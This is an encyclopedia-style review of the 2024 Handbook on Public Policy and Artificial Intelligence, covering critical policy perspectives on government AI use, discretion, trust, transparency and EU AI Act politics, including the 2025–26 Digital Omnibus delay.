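# The Handbook on Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence (Paul, Carmel and Cobbe, 2024)

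## What the Handbook is and how its editors frame AI policy

The *Handbook on Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) collects 31 scholarly chapters on how governments use AI, subsidise the industry that makes it, and write the laws that govern it. Governments use AI to answer citizens' questions, look for tax and benefit fraud, help diagnose patients, predict crime and check identities at borders. The editors are Regine Paul, a political scientist at the University of Bergen; Emma Carmel, a professor of governance and public policy at the University of Bath; and Jennifer Cobbe, who teaches law and technology at Cambridge. Paul prefers the plural "AI technologies" (AITs) because policy documents use "AI" for a range of data-driven and automated systems that have little else in common.

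Edward Elgar, an academic publisher in Cheltenham, released the 466-page book on 21 June 2024. It is a survey of research rather than a manual. The publisher recommends it first to students and scholars, in fields from public administration to computer science, and then to policy practitioners, civil society groups and regulators. After the editors' introduction, the chapters are divided into four parts.

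| Part | Subject | Chapters | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Key concepts, such as power and bureaucracy | 2–6 | Busch and Henriksen, "AI technologies and the reconfiguration of discretion in street-level bureaucracy" |
| II | Normative principles, such as ethics and trust | 7–14 | Aula and Erkkilä, "AI and transparency" |
| III | Political economy and regulation | 15–20 | Coglianese, "Procurement and artificial intelligence" |
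| IV | Practices on the ground | 21–31 | Whitfield, Wright and Hamblin, "AI in care: a solution to the 'care crisis' in England?" |

Part IV is the longest and covers topics from warfare to child protection. Part II is subtitled "deconstructing normative precepts", which suggests the editors' critical attitude. When a government document uses "trustworthy AI" to reassure the public, they ask whether the phrase protects anyone or only removes a political choice from public debate.

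### Critical policy studies and techno-solutionism

Suppose a benefits office takes ten weeks to decide a claim, and the responsible minister buys software to shorten the queue. The software scores each claim, approves the simple ones and sends the rest to a caseworker, marked with a warning. A conventional policy analyst would ask whether the wait got shorter, how much each decision now costs and how many decisions are wrong.

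An analyst in critical policy studies would first ask how the queue came to be seen as a problem of processing speed. The office may have lost a third of its staff, the rules may make people prove the same thing several times, or a policy of frequent reassessment may keep sending settled cases back to the start. Each diagnosis points to a different remedy, and a different person would have to pay for it or admit a mistake. By buying software, the office accepts one diagnosis without anyone having argued for it.

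Critical policy studies is a loose field. Stephanie Paterson, introducing a series on the blog of the journal *Policy & Politics*, describes approaches that variously examine institutions, material conditions and language, but share an attention to power and a commitment to social change. That commitment is relevant to the Handbook, which is partly about what its authors would like to see happen. Paul is an editor of the field's journal, *Critical Policy Studies*, whose aims include promoting democratic governance, according to the International Public Policy Association's *CPS Journal*.

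One method of policy analysis is the approach that the political theorist Carol Bacchi calls "What's the Problem Represented to be?". The analyst works back from a policy's proposed solution to the problem it presupposes. Bacchi (2025) recommends as a model a 2024 article in which Bao-Chau Pham and Sarah Davies asked what problems the European Union's AI Act is solving. One of the themes they found in the Act was technological solutionism.

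That term, or techno-solutionism for short, means the assumption that technology is the best answer to a social or administrative problem. It descends from the "technological fix", which the physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised in the 1960s as a way of resolving social problems with little change in how people behave. Paul and Kathrin Braun, of the University of Stuttgart, think AI has broadened the idea. In IPPA's *A new politics of techno-solutionism?*, their call for papers for a 2023 conference, they point out that data-based prediction promises to solve even problems that nobody has specified yet. This promise also creates demand for more data, more infrastructure and more partnerships with private firms. It appeals where budgets are tight, because a minister who can't hire more caseworkers may still get money for a digital project.

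This charge is perhaps too easy to make. If the queue really does come from paper forms that somebody retypes by hand, software is the right remedy and the minister deserves some credit. Paul doesn't deny this, but according to *Can critical policy studies outsmart AI?*, a short University of Bergen notice about her work, she wants a public conversation about where technology can and cannot advance democratic government.

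Paul and Braun also criticize other research on public-sector AI. They say ethicists and lawyers dominate it with proposals for principles and design standards, while a smaller group of rational-choice writers looks for rules that limit the risk without stifling innovation. In their view, both groups overlook the politics. In the benefits office example, the first group would try to make the score fair and explainable and the second would match the safeguards to the risk, but neither would ask why the office is scoring claimants at all. However, a claimant whose money has stopped probably gets more from an enforceable right to an explanation than from an account of the minister's motives. Cobbe is a lawyer herself, so the Handbook's editors are unlikely to think legal remedies are beside the point.

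### The three vantage points

In the *Introduction to the Handbook on Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Paul, Carmel and Cobbe begin by saying that the dominant accounts of AI, which promise better public decisions and services, often conflict with experience of the technology's limitations and illegal effects. They offer three "vantage points" for studying this conflict.

The word "often" needs some care, because Paul and Braun's examples of harm can't establish how frequently the promises fail. The examples include Australia's robodebt scandal and the predicted exam grades of British pupils during the pandemic, both notorious. Such cases prove that the promises can fail badly, but scholars give much less attention to systems that work quietly.

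The first issue is how to define AI, including the political reasons for choosing one definition over another and the consequences for what regulation covers. In 2017 New York's city council created a task force to address the city's growing use of AI, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), its members soon got stuck on the phrase "automated decision systems". A city agency objected that the definition under discussion might cover simple spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had given up on settling how the city should use such systems and was only trying to say which types needed oversight. The agency's objection was reasonable, since nobody can enforce a rule that covers every spreadsheet, but the agency also had an interest in a narrower definition, because a broad one means more oversight of agencies.

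In the benefits office, the same argument would determine whether any safeguard applies. The supplier might sell its product to the minister as AI and later describe it to a regulator as a plain set of rules. If the law covers only systems that learn from data, it doesn't cover a fixed scoring formula, even though a claimant would notice no difference. Legislators could instead define the scope by effect and cover any software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person. This seems better, but the dispute would then be about the word "largely", because the supplier will say that a caseworker signs off every flagged claim. Campaigners are still contesting the vocabulary. The first chapter of Open Rights Group's *Rights vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI in the British public sector, is titled "What is 'AI'? Marketing and Mythmaking".

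From the second vantage point, the researcher looks at practices, meaning what people in a particular place do with the technology. Paul, Carmel and Cobbe call these practices "contradictory and ambivalent" and list their components: meanings, strategic actions, the affordances of the technology (what its design makes easy or hard), and material or digital objects with their effects. The benefits office has all of them. The minister sees the software as modernisation, while caseworkers may see it as a threat to their jobs. A manager uses the new figures as a reason not to fill vacancies, which is a strategic action. The screen shows a red flag and an "accept" button but has no box for a caseworker's doubts, so accepting the flag takes one click and overruling it takes a phone call. The objects include a database full of old addresses.

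The contradiction appears in the results. First decisions now take four weeks instead of ten, but appeals have doubled, so the backlog has moved to the tribunal. Another office, with experienced staff who ignore bad flags, could use the same software without this problem. If results depend on the office in this way, evaluating the software in general is of little use, and a good result in one office is weak evidence about another. Studying a single office has a similar limitation, because a researcher can learn a great deal about it in a year but the findings are hard to apply elsewhere.

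The last vantage point takes in political economy, the study of how economic interests, markets and state power shape one another. The editors place local practices within an "uneven political economy of AI technology production" and ask what follows for global justice. For the benefits office, this means asking who owns the model, whose servers it runs on, and who labelled its training documents and for what wage. It also means asking whether the office can change a rule without paying the supplier, or leave without losing its records. The Open Rights Group's first chapter has sections on human labour, supply chains and environmental impact, so it treats these as part of what AI is made of.

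The unevenness is greater for states that buy nearly everything from abroad. Carolina Isaza, whose paper Paul and Braun accepted for their IPPA panel, compared AI policy documents from Latin American countries and found that governments described their administrative capacity as low and their dependence on private companies and the Global North as high. In *Critical Approaches to AI Policy*, Chiu (2026) reported a researcher's account that South Africa had to withdraw its national AI policy framework for a time because the text relied on a Western-trained model that had made things up. In her Handbook chapter, *Decolonial critique in AI policy-making and policy analysis*, Catriona Gray traces such relations to colonialism and calls for a more critical account of the state's role in them.

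This perspective is also the hardest to apply to a single purchase. A manager in the benefits office can redesign a screen and a legislator can redraft a definition, but neither has much influence over who owns the world's data centres. They probably have the most influence through procurement, because a buyer can refuse a contract that would lock the office into one supplier.

### Where the framework came from

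The three vantage points grew out of an article Paul wrote alone, *Can critical policy studies outsmart AI?* (2022). She argued that two common ways of treating AITs are "conceptually flawed and democratically problematic". One presents them as a remedy for slow, inefficient and biased government, and the other regulates them as a matter of rational risk analysis. She proposed three lines of inquiry for critical scholars, which the 2023 conference call turned into questions.

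| Paul's article, 2022 | Conference call, 2023 | Handbook introduction, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and values that shape how people see and use AITs | How techno-solutionist framings arise, and who contests them | Politics of defining AI and the scope of regulation |
| AITs as a contingent practice of people and machines | How sectors, countries and agencies adapt the technology | Contradictory practices in particular settings |
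| How "smart" government and AIT regulation interact with inequality and power | What dominant interpretations mean for digital sovereignty, data justice and the environment | Uneven political economy of AI production, and global justice |

The interest in practice changed least, though the editors widened it from human-machine interaction to include strategy and objects. In 2022 Paul discussed regulation together with inequality and power, but in 2024 the editors grouped the scope of regulation with definition. This change could reflect the EU's negotiations in those years over its AI Act, whose definition of AI determines which products the law covers, or the addition of Cobbe, who has legal training, as a co-author.

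Paul's earlier concern was with what governments do with AITs and how they regulate them. The introduction's main addition is production, meaning who makes the technology and on what terms. It also drops the word "emancipatory", which described her third line of inquiry. A vantage point is looser than a research agenda, and it suits a book whose many authors need not share the same politics. The older idea is still visible in *Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (Carmel, Paul and Cobbe, 2024), a version of the introduction under its earlier title, whose abstract refers to "three key lines of critical inquiry".

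### The book among its neighbours

Two other large reference works cover related subjects. *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (Bullock, Chen and colleagues, 2025; the year is that of the Indian hardback) has 49 chapters over 1,096 pages. It is the broader book, with a section on economics that includes chapters on technological unemployment and shared prosperity, and another on international politics that includes the balance of power. *Research Handbook on Public Management and Artificial Intelligence* (Charalabidis, Medaglia and van Noordt, 2024), which Edward Elgar published four months before Paul, Carmel and Cobbe's volume, is shorter and more practical. Its 15 chapters deal with how public bodies adopt AI, and one proposes a "readiness framework" for offices that want to do so.

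The chapter titles show how the two books differ in tone. In the book edited by Charalabidis and his colleagues, Luis Felipe Luna-Reyes and Teresa Harrison draw lessons for "enterprise data governance" from algorithms that profile jobseekers. In the one edited by Paul and her colleagues, Lyndal Sleep and Joanna Redden write about "failed automation" and "neoliberal punitive automated welfare". An official who has already decided to buy the queue software would want the first book. The second is more useful to someone still deciding whether to buy it, who would ideally read both, because a purchase can be both politically dubious and badly managed.

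Judging by its chapter titles, the Handbook has one chapter on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which is Juan David Gutiérrez's on their use in judicial decisions. It has none on catastrophic risk or on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Bullock and colleagues' volume comes closer, with Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit's "Aligned with Whom?" and a chapter by Toby Shevlane on the safe deployment of AI. This gap in the Handbook looks more like a choice of subject than a consequence of the framework, because anyone could ask from the first vantage point who gains when AI policy turns towards future catastrophe, and which present harms then drop out of regulation.

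No independent review of the book seems to have appeared, so it is hard to say how well other scholars think it succeeds. The six endorsements that accompany the publisher's description are promotional and come from people close to the project. Paul and Braun recommend work by two of them, Lina Dencik and Ronit Justo-Hanani, in their call for papers, and a third, Gianluca Misuraca, co-wrote two chapters of the public management handbook. The University of Bath's record of the introduction lists only three citations. The wider programme continues. The chairs of a 2025 IPPA conference panel, *Governing the ungovernable?*, wanted to bring critical policy studies together with critical data studies, whose scholars they thought the field had neglected.

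## Power, discretion and the language of ethical and trustworthy AI

In Part I of the *Handbook on Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence*, the contributors ask how AI technologies affect concepts that political scientists already use. In Part II, they examine the terms governments use to promise good AI, with chapters by Sun-ha Hong on bias, Matthias Leese on interoperability and Federica Lucivero on environmental sustainability, and others on ethics, transparency and trust.

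### Power

A benefits office has power over claimants even without software, so the question is what the software changes. Ulbricht (2024), in *Power in AI and public policy*, assumes that the public debate about AI is itself a power struggle over who sets the rules for society's future. She then classifies conceptions of power by ontological and dimensional distinctions. In power theory, ontological distinctions concern what power is. Some theorists see it as something an actor holds and uses, and others as a feature of relations and structures that works without anyone intending it. Dimensional distinctions concern where to look for power. In Steven Lukes's version, a researcher can look at who wins open decisions, who keeps matters off the agenda, and who shapes what other people want.

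Ulbricht cites a 2005 article on international politics in which Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall distinguish four kinds of power. Their four kinds illustrate how such a classification is useful.

| Kind of power | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | One actor directly controls another | The office stops a claimant's money |
| Institutional | Actors affect others at a distance, through rules and procedures | The supplier updates its scoring model, and every office that rents it follows |
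| Structural | Social positions give people unequal capacities | Claimants must hand over bank records, while the office need not show its own files |
| Productive | Shared categories and knowledge define kinds of people | Staff begin to speak of "high-risk claimants" |

A tribunal can address compulsory power by giving a claimant her money back, but it can do little about the supplier's updates or the new category.

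Ulbricht relates the different conceptions to three current debates. The first is about the use of AI in public policy, as in the benefits office. The second is about regulation, especially who writes the duties and who escapes them, as when the New York agency objected to a broad definition of automated systems. In the third, participants use AI as an occasion to criticise the whole social order and propose a new one. In *A roadmap for action*, for example, the AI Now Institute wants campaigners to organise workers, target the ways the industry works against ordinary people, and adopt a "zero-trust" policy agenda.

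Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, use a simpler scheme of instrumental, structural and discursive power, and ask what governments and companies gain from each in matters of violence, markets and rights. Researchers can easily find power with either scheme, but that doesn't show that software caused it. A paper form also sorts people into categories, so a researcher who wants to attribute the effect to software has to compare the office before and after the software arrived. Ulbricht's starting assumption needs similar care, since some disputes about AI, such as how often a score is wrong, have factual answers that don't depend on who is in the dispute.

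### Discretion

Discretion is an official's room for judgment when applying a rule to a particular person. The political scientist Michael Lipsky made it central to the study of "street-level bureaucrats", the police officers, teachers and caseworkers who deal with the public directly. Suppose a claimant submits a form three weeks late because she was in hospital. A caseworker can read the discharge letter and accept the form. If software rejects every form more than fourteen days late, whoever wrote its specification decided her case months earlier.

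The designers of a score make larger judgments than this. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 contain a serious error. With a low threshold, the software flags 1,500 claims and catches 180 of the 200. With a high threshold, it flags 400 and catches 120. The low threshold catches 60 more errors but delays 1,040 more people whose claims were sound. Choosing between the two means weighing public money against hardship, which is ordinarily a politician's job. Here the threshold may be a number in a settings file, entered by someone who may work for the supplier.

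Scholars have described this shift for over twenty years. As Ranerup recounts in *Digital discretion*, Zouridis and colleagues warned in 2002 that in a "system-level bureaucracy" discretion passes to the people who program the systems. By 2020 they thought automated decisions might end discretion in decision-making altogether. Young, Bullock and Lecy say in *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance* that advances in AI are accelerating the move away from the street level. The evidence that discretion has moved completely is still limited.

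Peter André Busch and Helle Zinner Henriksen, who wrote the Handbook's chapter on the subject, call the change a "reconfiguration" in their title, a milder word. Their earlier review, *Digital discretion*, covers 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017 and suggests that technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. In the case of the late form, the fourteen-day rule treats the claimant like everyone else and protects her neighbour from a caseworker who dislikes him, but nobody reads the discharge letter. The review is old for this subject, since a caseworker who asks a language model to summarise a file has a very different tool from one who receives a red flag. In *Opportunities and challenges of digitized discretionary practices*, Busch, Henriksen and Sæbø note that earlier researchers had found technology both enabling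 and constraining discretion, and look for the reason in how public service workers react to it.

Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI in government is often more like an indifferent street-level bureaucrat than the neutral instrument or policymaker to which moral analyses usually compare it. This seems right in the case of the late form. It is less clear that indifference is always worse, because an official who cares about some claimants may care less about others.

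Two other chapters place discretion in a wider setting. Heidelberg (2024), in *What's old is new*, argues that AI perfects bureaucracy instead of freeing society from it. He therefore doubts that regulation or democratisation can bring AI under meaningful human control, a thesis he extended to book length in *Nobody's Decision* (2025). Frans af Malmborg and Jarle Trondal write on "the logics of public sector organizations". Other contributors cite their chapter when discussing institutional filtering, which is the way established traditions and values affect what a government does with a new policy idea.

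Schmitz and Bryson, of the Hertie School in Berlin, answer Heidelberg's pessimism in recent work. They accept that opaque systems can threaten a bureaucracy's rationality and legitimacy, but argue that a bureaucracy can always adopt AI in ways that increase both, provided it designs the institution as carefully as the software. In the benefits office, this could mean publishing the threshold, having elected councillors vote on it and giving caseworkers a button to overrule a flag. Nothing in the nature of bureaucracy seems to rule out these measures, but the minister who bought the software to save staff time may not want to pay for them.

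### Depoliticisation

To depoliticise a choice is to present it as a technical, ethical or managerial matter, so that it escapes public dispute. Rönnblom, Carlsson and Padden (2024) raise the charge against AI ethics in the title of their chapter, "AI and ethics: policies of de-politicisation?" The case for answering yes, which other critics have made in parts, goes like this:

1. When a government uses AITs on the public, some groups gain and others lose, so the decision is political.
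2. An ethics policy describes the decision in terms that nobody opposes, such as fairness and transparency.
3. Once everyone has agreed on the principles, only their application seems to remain, and that is work for experts with checklists and audits.
4. The experts can improve a system, but they have no mandate to ask whether the government should have it or who should bear its costs.

If all this is true, the conflict of interests continues without a forum in which people can argue about it.

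The claim about terms that nobody opposes has good support in *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024), chapter 13 of the Handbook, which shows how opposing parties use the same word. Civil society groups appeal to transparency to demand regulation, companies appeal to transparent markets to resist it, and developers appeal to technological openness to release products faster, so all three can sign the same declaration.

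Mussgnug (2024) argues that experts who apply "responsible AI" to fields such as medicine and welfare as though the technology were ethically new territory can legitimise a disregard for the norms those fields already have. For instance, a benefits office may already owe claimants a hearing before it stops their money. An AI system that scores claimants could pass a fairness audit without anybody noticing that they no longer get that hearing.

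The fourth premise is the weakest. An ethics board can reject a system if its founders gave it that power, and nothing about ethics prevents them from doing so. In *New book out now*, Mühlhoff describes an ethics that starts from power, treats responsibility as collective and calls for stronger regulation. The word "depoliticisation" also implies that the matter was once subject to political debate, which most administrative software never was. A journalist or an opposition politician may first hear of such software through a published ethics policy.

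Researchers can test the charge on actual documents using Bacchi's method, which works back from a proposed solution to the problem it implies. The analyst asks what assumptions support this version of the problem, where it came from, what it leaves unmentioned, and what effects it has on what people can say, how they see themselves or how they live. Finally, she asks the same questions about her own proposals.

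In Bacchi's account of their article on the AI Act, Pham and Davies read AI policy documents that the European Commission and its expert group published between April 2018 and April 2021. They worked backwards from the Act's solution, its tiers of risk, to the two problems it implied, which were that Europe needs AI to be productive and that some AI threatens the rights of European citizens. These problems conflict, and the idea of risk reconciles them by letting regulators restrict dangerous uses and promote the rest. Pham and Davies paid particular attention to the effect on Europe's view of itself as an exceptional actor whose AI is more trustworthy than that of others. They also asked who was missing from the documents and whether the rights of "citizens" extended to migrants. They found that the documents presented citizens mostly as participants in markets.

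This is a clear case of a political trade-off turning into a classification exercise. But the documents Pham and Davies analyse stop at the Commission's first proposal. Before the Act passed in 2024, legislators required public bodies to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and gave individuals a right to an explanation. Three years of open political bargaining therefore changed what the risk tiers meant. Pham and Davies acknowledge that they left industry, the media, national governments and campaigners out of their analysis.

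One difficulty with Bacchi's theory is that she holds there are no problems as such, only representations of problems. An analyst who takes this literally can show that a ministry described its backlog in a self-serving way but has trouble saying that the description was false, even though whether it was false matters a good deal to the claimant.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) complicate the charge in *Creating certainty where there is none*. They think AI has become more political since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, with more public attention and more polarised views. They treat AI as a "mobilising concept", one that people use to bring about a future as well as to describe it. They analysed 31 English-language texts, mostly by prominent technology commentators: thirteen by enthusiasts, ten by people who feared catastrophe, five by critics of both camps, and three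 that presented several views. In these debates they found recurring claims that equate human and machine intelligence, credit AI with agency while hiding the people who build it, favour particular economic interests, and treat the future in a way that leaves less room for democratic intervention.

So a subject can get wide news coverage and still offer voters little to decide, because if powerful AI is coming regardless, the only choice left is how to adapt. The sample is small and hand-picked, though, and cannot show that the texts changed what any voter or legislator did. Part of the technical criticism is also out of date. The paper compares claims about AI with the science of the time to find those that went beyond experience, and AI systems have since matched some of the bolder claims. This doesn't weaken the political criticism, because a correct forecast of what machines can do doesn't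 settle who should own them or where a government should use them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is whether something deserves trust, while trust is an attitude people have towards it, so a system can easily have one without the other. Claimants may fear the office's software even if it makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, and they may like a friendly chatbot on the office's website that gives wrong advice. Rory Gillis, Johann Laux and Brent Mittelstadt distinguish the two in the title of their Handbook chapter, "Trust and trustworthiness in artificial intelligence". In a separate article with Sandra Wachter, Laux and Mittelstadt criticised the AI Act for conflating trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. A regulator can decide that a risk is acceptable even if the people who bear it have no reason to trust the system.

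Psychologists also consider trusting behaviour. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review cases in which people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, and cases in which people use a system they say they don't trust. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgments about as much on the advice of either. Usage figures are therefore poor evidence of trust in the AI systems that public services use. Benefits claimants, for example, will use the benefits office's system whatever they think of it, because they can't go to another office.

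Some philosophers object to calling AI trustworthy at all. On their view, trust requires good will or a response to obligations, and software has neither, so people can only rely on it. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al opposes applying "trust" or "trustworthiness" to relations between humans and AI, though he takes seriously the reply that people do report trusting AI, and that they also trust animals and institutions. Psychologists have some evidence for that reply, since participants in one study thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The philosophers' point is still useful for policy, because the phrase "trustworthy AI" directs attention to the product, while the people who could betray a claimant's trust are the minister, the manager and the supplier.

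Governments also have reason to like the phrase because distrust slows adoption. Aula and Erkkilä point out that this makes trust a policy goal, but accountability may slow adoption too, so the two aims conflict. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, counts narratives and rhetoric among the things that make up trustworthy AI, along with users' perceptions, the network of companies involved and regulation. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, find the Commission's framework too narrow because technical and legal measures for a better product don't capture the social relations in which people come to trust generative AI. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also separates trust from trustworthiness and describes trust as dependent on context. A sensible aim would be for people to trust good systems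 and distrust bad ones, but a government that simply wants more trust will count well-founded distrust as a failure.

### Disclosure, explanation and context

Transparency, the usual remedy for distrust, also covers different things. Disclosure means publishing information about a system, while explanation means giving a particular person an account of a decision that she can understand and use. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* is for disclosure. Public bodies use it to report on tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact with the public directly, but they may withhold details that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests or help people game the system. Amsterdam and Helsinki publish similar registers. A claimant could learn from an entry in one of these that her office scores claims, but not why it flagged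 hers.

David Berry, who wrote the Handbook's chapter on explainability, defends the second idea as a democratic one in *Explanatory publics* (Berry, 2021). He proposes a "social right to explanation", under which institutions would have to justify the knowledge hidden in their computational systems. Listing the five variables that most affect a score would not be enough. Such a list might show the claimant that her change of address raised her score, but she wants to know why moving house should count against anyone.

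It is uncertain whether explanations make people more trusting. Aula and Erkkilä cite an experiment by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen in which explaining a decision increased citizens' trust more than giving access to the system did. But Everett and colleagues look at a wider set of studies and call the evidence on interpretability mixed. This may matter less than it seems, because a good explanation of a bad decision ought to reduce trust.

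Neither form of transparency amounts to accountability, which also requires somebody able to act on the information. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials told wrongly accused families that they could not see the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly cited the algorithm as the justification for decisions. Better access would have helped those families, but Aula and Erkkilä doubt that it is enough in general, because most citizens lack the expertise or money to challenge a system, and some harmful practices are legal. Outsiders can partly get round secrecy with an algorithmic audit, which compares a system's results across groups without opening the system itself. Such an audit can reveal that the office flags migrants twice as often as others, but only a court, a regulator or a legislature can make the office stop.

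A complete view of the model would also leave out much of what goes wrong. In the interview *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?*, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh (2023) make a case related to their Handbook chapter, "Accounting for context in AI technologies". They describe systems assembled from components that different organisations build and control. Each organisation sees only part of the chain, the parts change quickly, and legal responsibility is hard to assign.

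The benefits office's model might have passed every test on clean data. But the office then feeds it a database full of old addresses, a contractor converts the date formats, and the screen makes it much easier to accept a flag than to overrule it. An inspector who examined only the model would find nothing wrong. She would have to follow a single claim from the form to the final letter and ask at each step who could have changed the result. At the end of the chain she would probably reach Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which Cobbe names as the main companies able to run the most advanced systems as a service. A local benefits office has little hope of inspecting any of them.

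### When principles become duties

Defenders of ethics policy can point out that the 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group helped to inspire the AI Act. When the Act was still a proposal, Aula and Erkkilä thought it might contain no explicit legal duties of transparency, but the final version includes them. For example, if a public authority refuses someone a benefit on the basis of a high-risk system's output, that person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision.

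The courts have moved in the same direction under older law. Aula and Erkkilä described the right to explanation in the EU's data protection regulation as a goal without a legal duty behind it. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Citizens can therefore enforce a right to an explanation, which disclosure alone does not satisfy. Transparency began in ethics guidelines as a word everyone could agree to, and Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, traces its passage in EU regulation "from metaphor to governance tool".

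The critics can reply that something is lost when ethical language becomes law. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, found "logics of secrecy" in the draft AI Act. The office's fixed scoring formula may not meet the Act's definition of AI, in which case the duties would not apply to it, and the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Ericson, Carli and colleagues go further and argue that the Act puts growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare, and sidelines democratic control.

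The defenders have the stronger argument against the general charge. A principle that leads to a court order is still political, and campaigners would be foolish to give it up because companies also like the word. So far, though, the rights that have emerged belong mainly to individuals who have already received a decision. A claimant can use one to find out why the software flagged her, but it gives her no say in where the office sets the threshold. The 1,040 people whose sound claims were delayed may never learn that anyone chose that threshold.

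## Why states regulate AI: competition, dependence and colonial history

The EU law that lets people ask what part software played in the refusal of their benefits claims also sets the terms on which companies can sell that software in 27 countries. Part III of the *Handbook on Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence* covers what governments gain from making such rules and what happens to countries that mostly follow rules made by others.

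### The competition state

A competition state uses its policies, including regulation, to make its economy more competitive internationally. The political scientist Philip Cerny, who developed the idea, argued in *Paradoxes of the Competition State* that states trying to adapt to global markets may end up intervening and regulating more, even though the name suggests a government that does less of both. By 2010, in *The competition state today*, he saw competitiveness as the core of a new way of governing, in which the state exposes its citizens to international pressures so that they keep up.

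Regine Paul applies the idea to AI in chapter 20, which she also released as a preprint, *The Politics of Regulating Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. She reviews social science research on AI regulation and compares it with older research on how governments regulate technology. In her view, scholars of AI repeat earlier work because they ignore research on fields such as nanotechnology and aviation, and they seldom connect their accounts with one another. She also repeats her earlier complaint that parts of the literature leave out the politics. Her own examples concern how the European Commission presented its proposed AI Act and tried to put it into effect, and they draw on Commission documents and semi-structured interviews with experts.

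This is good evidence of how the Commission justified the Act but weaker evidence of the Commission's motives, since officials may describe the same law differently to industry and to civil rights groups. It also concerns the proposal, which Parliament and the member states later renegotiated.

Ulnicane (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in the European Union*, quotes the European Commission's 2018 ambition for Europe to become "the world-leading region for developing and deploying cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI". Here "ethical" is a quality of the product, like "cutting-edge".

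Common rules create a market. Without them, a company selling claims software might have to satisfy 27 national laws, whereas a single European law lets it prove compliance once. Fortune (2025) reported that EU leaders have argued that clear, comprehensive rules make life easier. Rules can also increase demand. A benefits office manager who fears a scandal may put off buying software, but she has less to worry about if the law requires the supplier to test it first. The AI Act's stated purpose, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, is to "promote the uptake" of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

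If this is right, risk regulation has industrial aims as well as protective ones. Banning the most alarming uses protects the reputation of other AI products, and the duties for high-risk systems work like a quality mark. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) takes a similarly broad view of industrial policy, including competition law and digital regulation when governments use them to favour national companies.

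Companies fought the Act, which is an obvious objection to Paul's view. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate the downstream firms that build products on general-purpose models, rather than the models' providers. Companies don't usually lobby against laws that benefit them. But a law that burdens American suppliers could still suit European industry, and large firms can bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Paul's view is harder to reconcile with the AI Now Institute's finding that some European policymakers undermined guardrails in their eagerness to speed up AI. These policymakers evidently thought the rules would hurt their own companies.

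Some of the Act is also hard to explain commercially. It bans predictive policing based on profiling, and systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation. Neither ban would matter much to a hospital choosing diagnostic software. The simpler explanation is that legislators thought these uses were wrong.

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how the American federal government has moved towards state influence over the entire range of AI technology, mainly to win a race with China, and has come closer to the Chinese model as a result. If the United States, China and Europe all want to win, that wish can't explain why only Europe chose this kind of law. The reason may be Europe's tradition of fundamental rights, or that it has few large AI companies to protect.

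Paul's later work leaves more room for this. Her encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes three roles for states. They regulate to reduce the most serious social risks and, increasingly, to limit monopolies. They use policy, from research funding to regulation, to compete. They also create demand for AI by adopting data-driven corporate methods in their own administration. One law can therefore have both a protective and a competitive purpose, and researchers can study which purpose prevails when the two conflict.

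### The Digital Omnibus

They came into conflict in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 and that the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

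Systems for stand-alone uses such as education, employment, policing and essential services now have until 2 December 2027 to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, a delay of sixteen months, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months. Until December 2027, the Act does not oblige suppliers of high-risk benefits software to provide risk management, data checks, logging or human oversight.

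One reason for the Commission's delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards it requested in 2023. Companies normally follow these detailed specifications to show that they meet an EU product law. Another reason was European competitiveness. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the package as a response to the Draghi report on the subject, and says it aims to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2029.

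The delay counts against the more specific argument about the Act, that protective rules build a market by creating trust. A government that saw the high-risk duties as a quality mark for European products would have hurried to introduce them, not put them in a package for reducing burdens. A supporter of Paul's view could still claim the delay as confirmation, since the EU put competitiveness first as soon as protection got in its way. But if competitiveness explains both a strict law and its postponement, it risks explaining any outcome.

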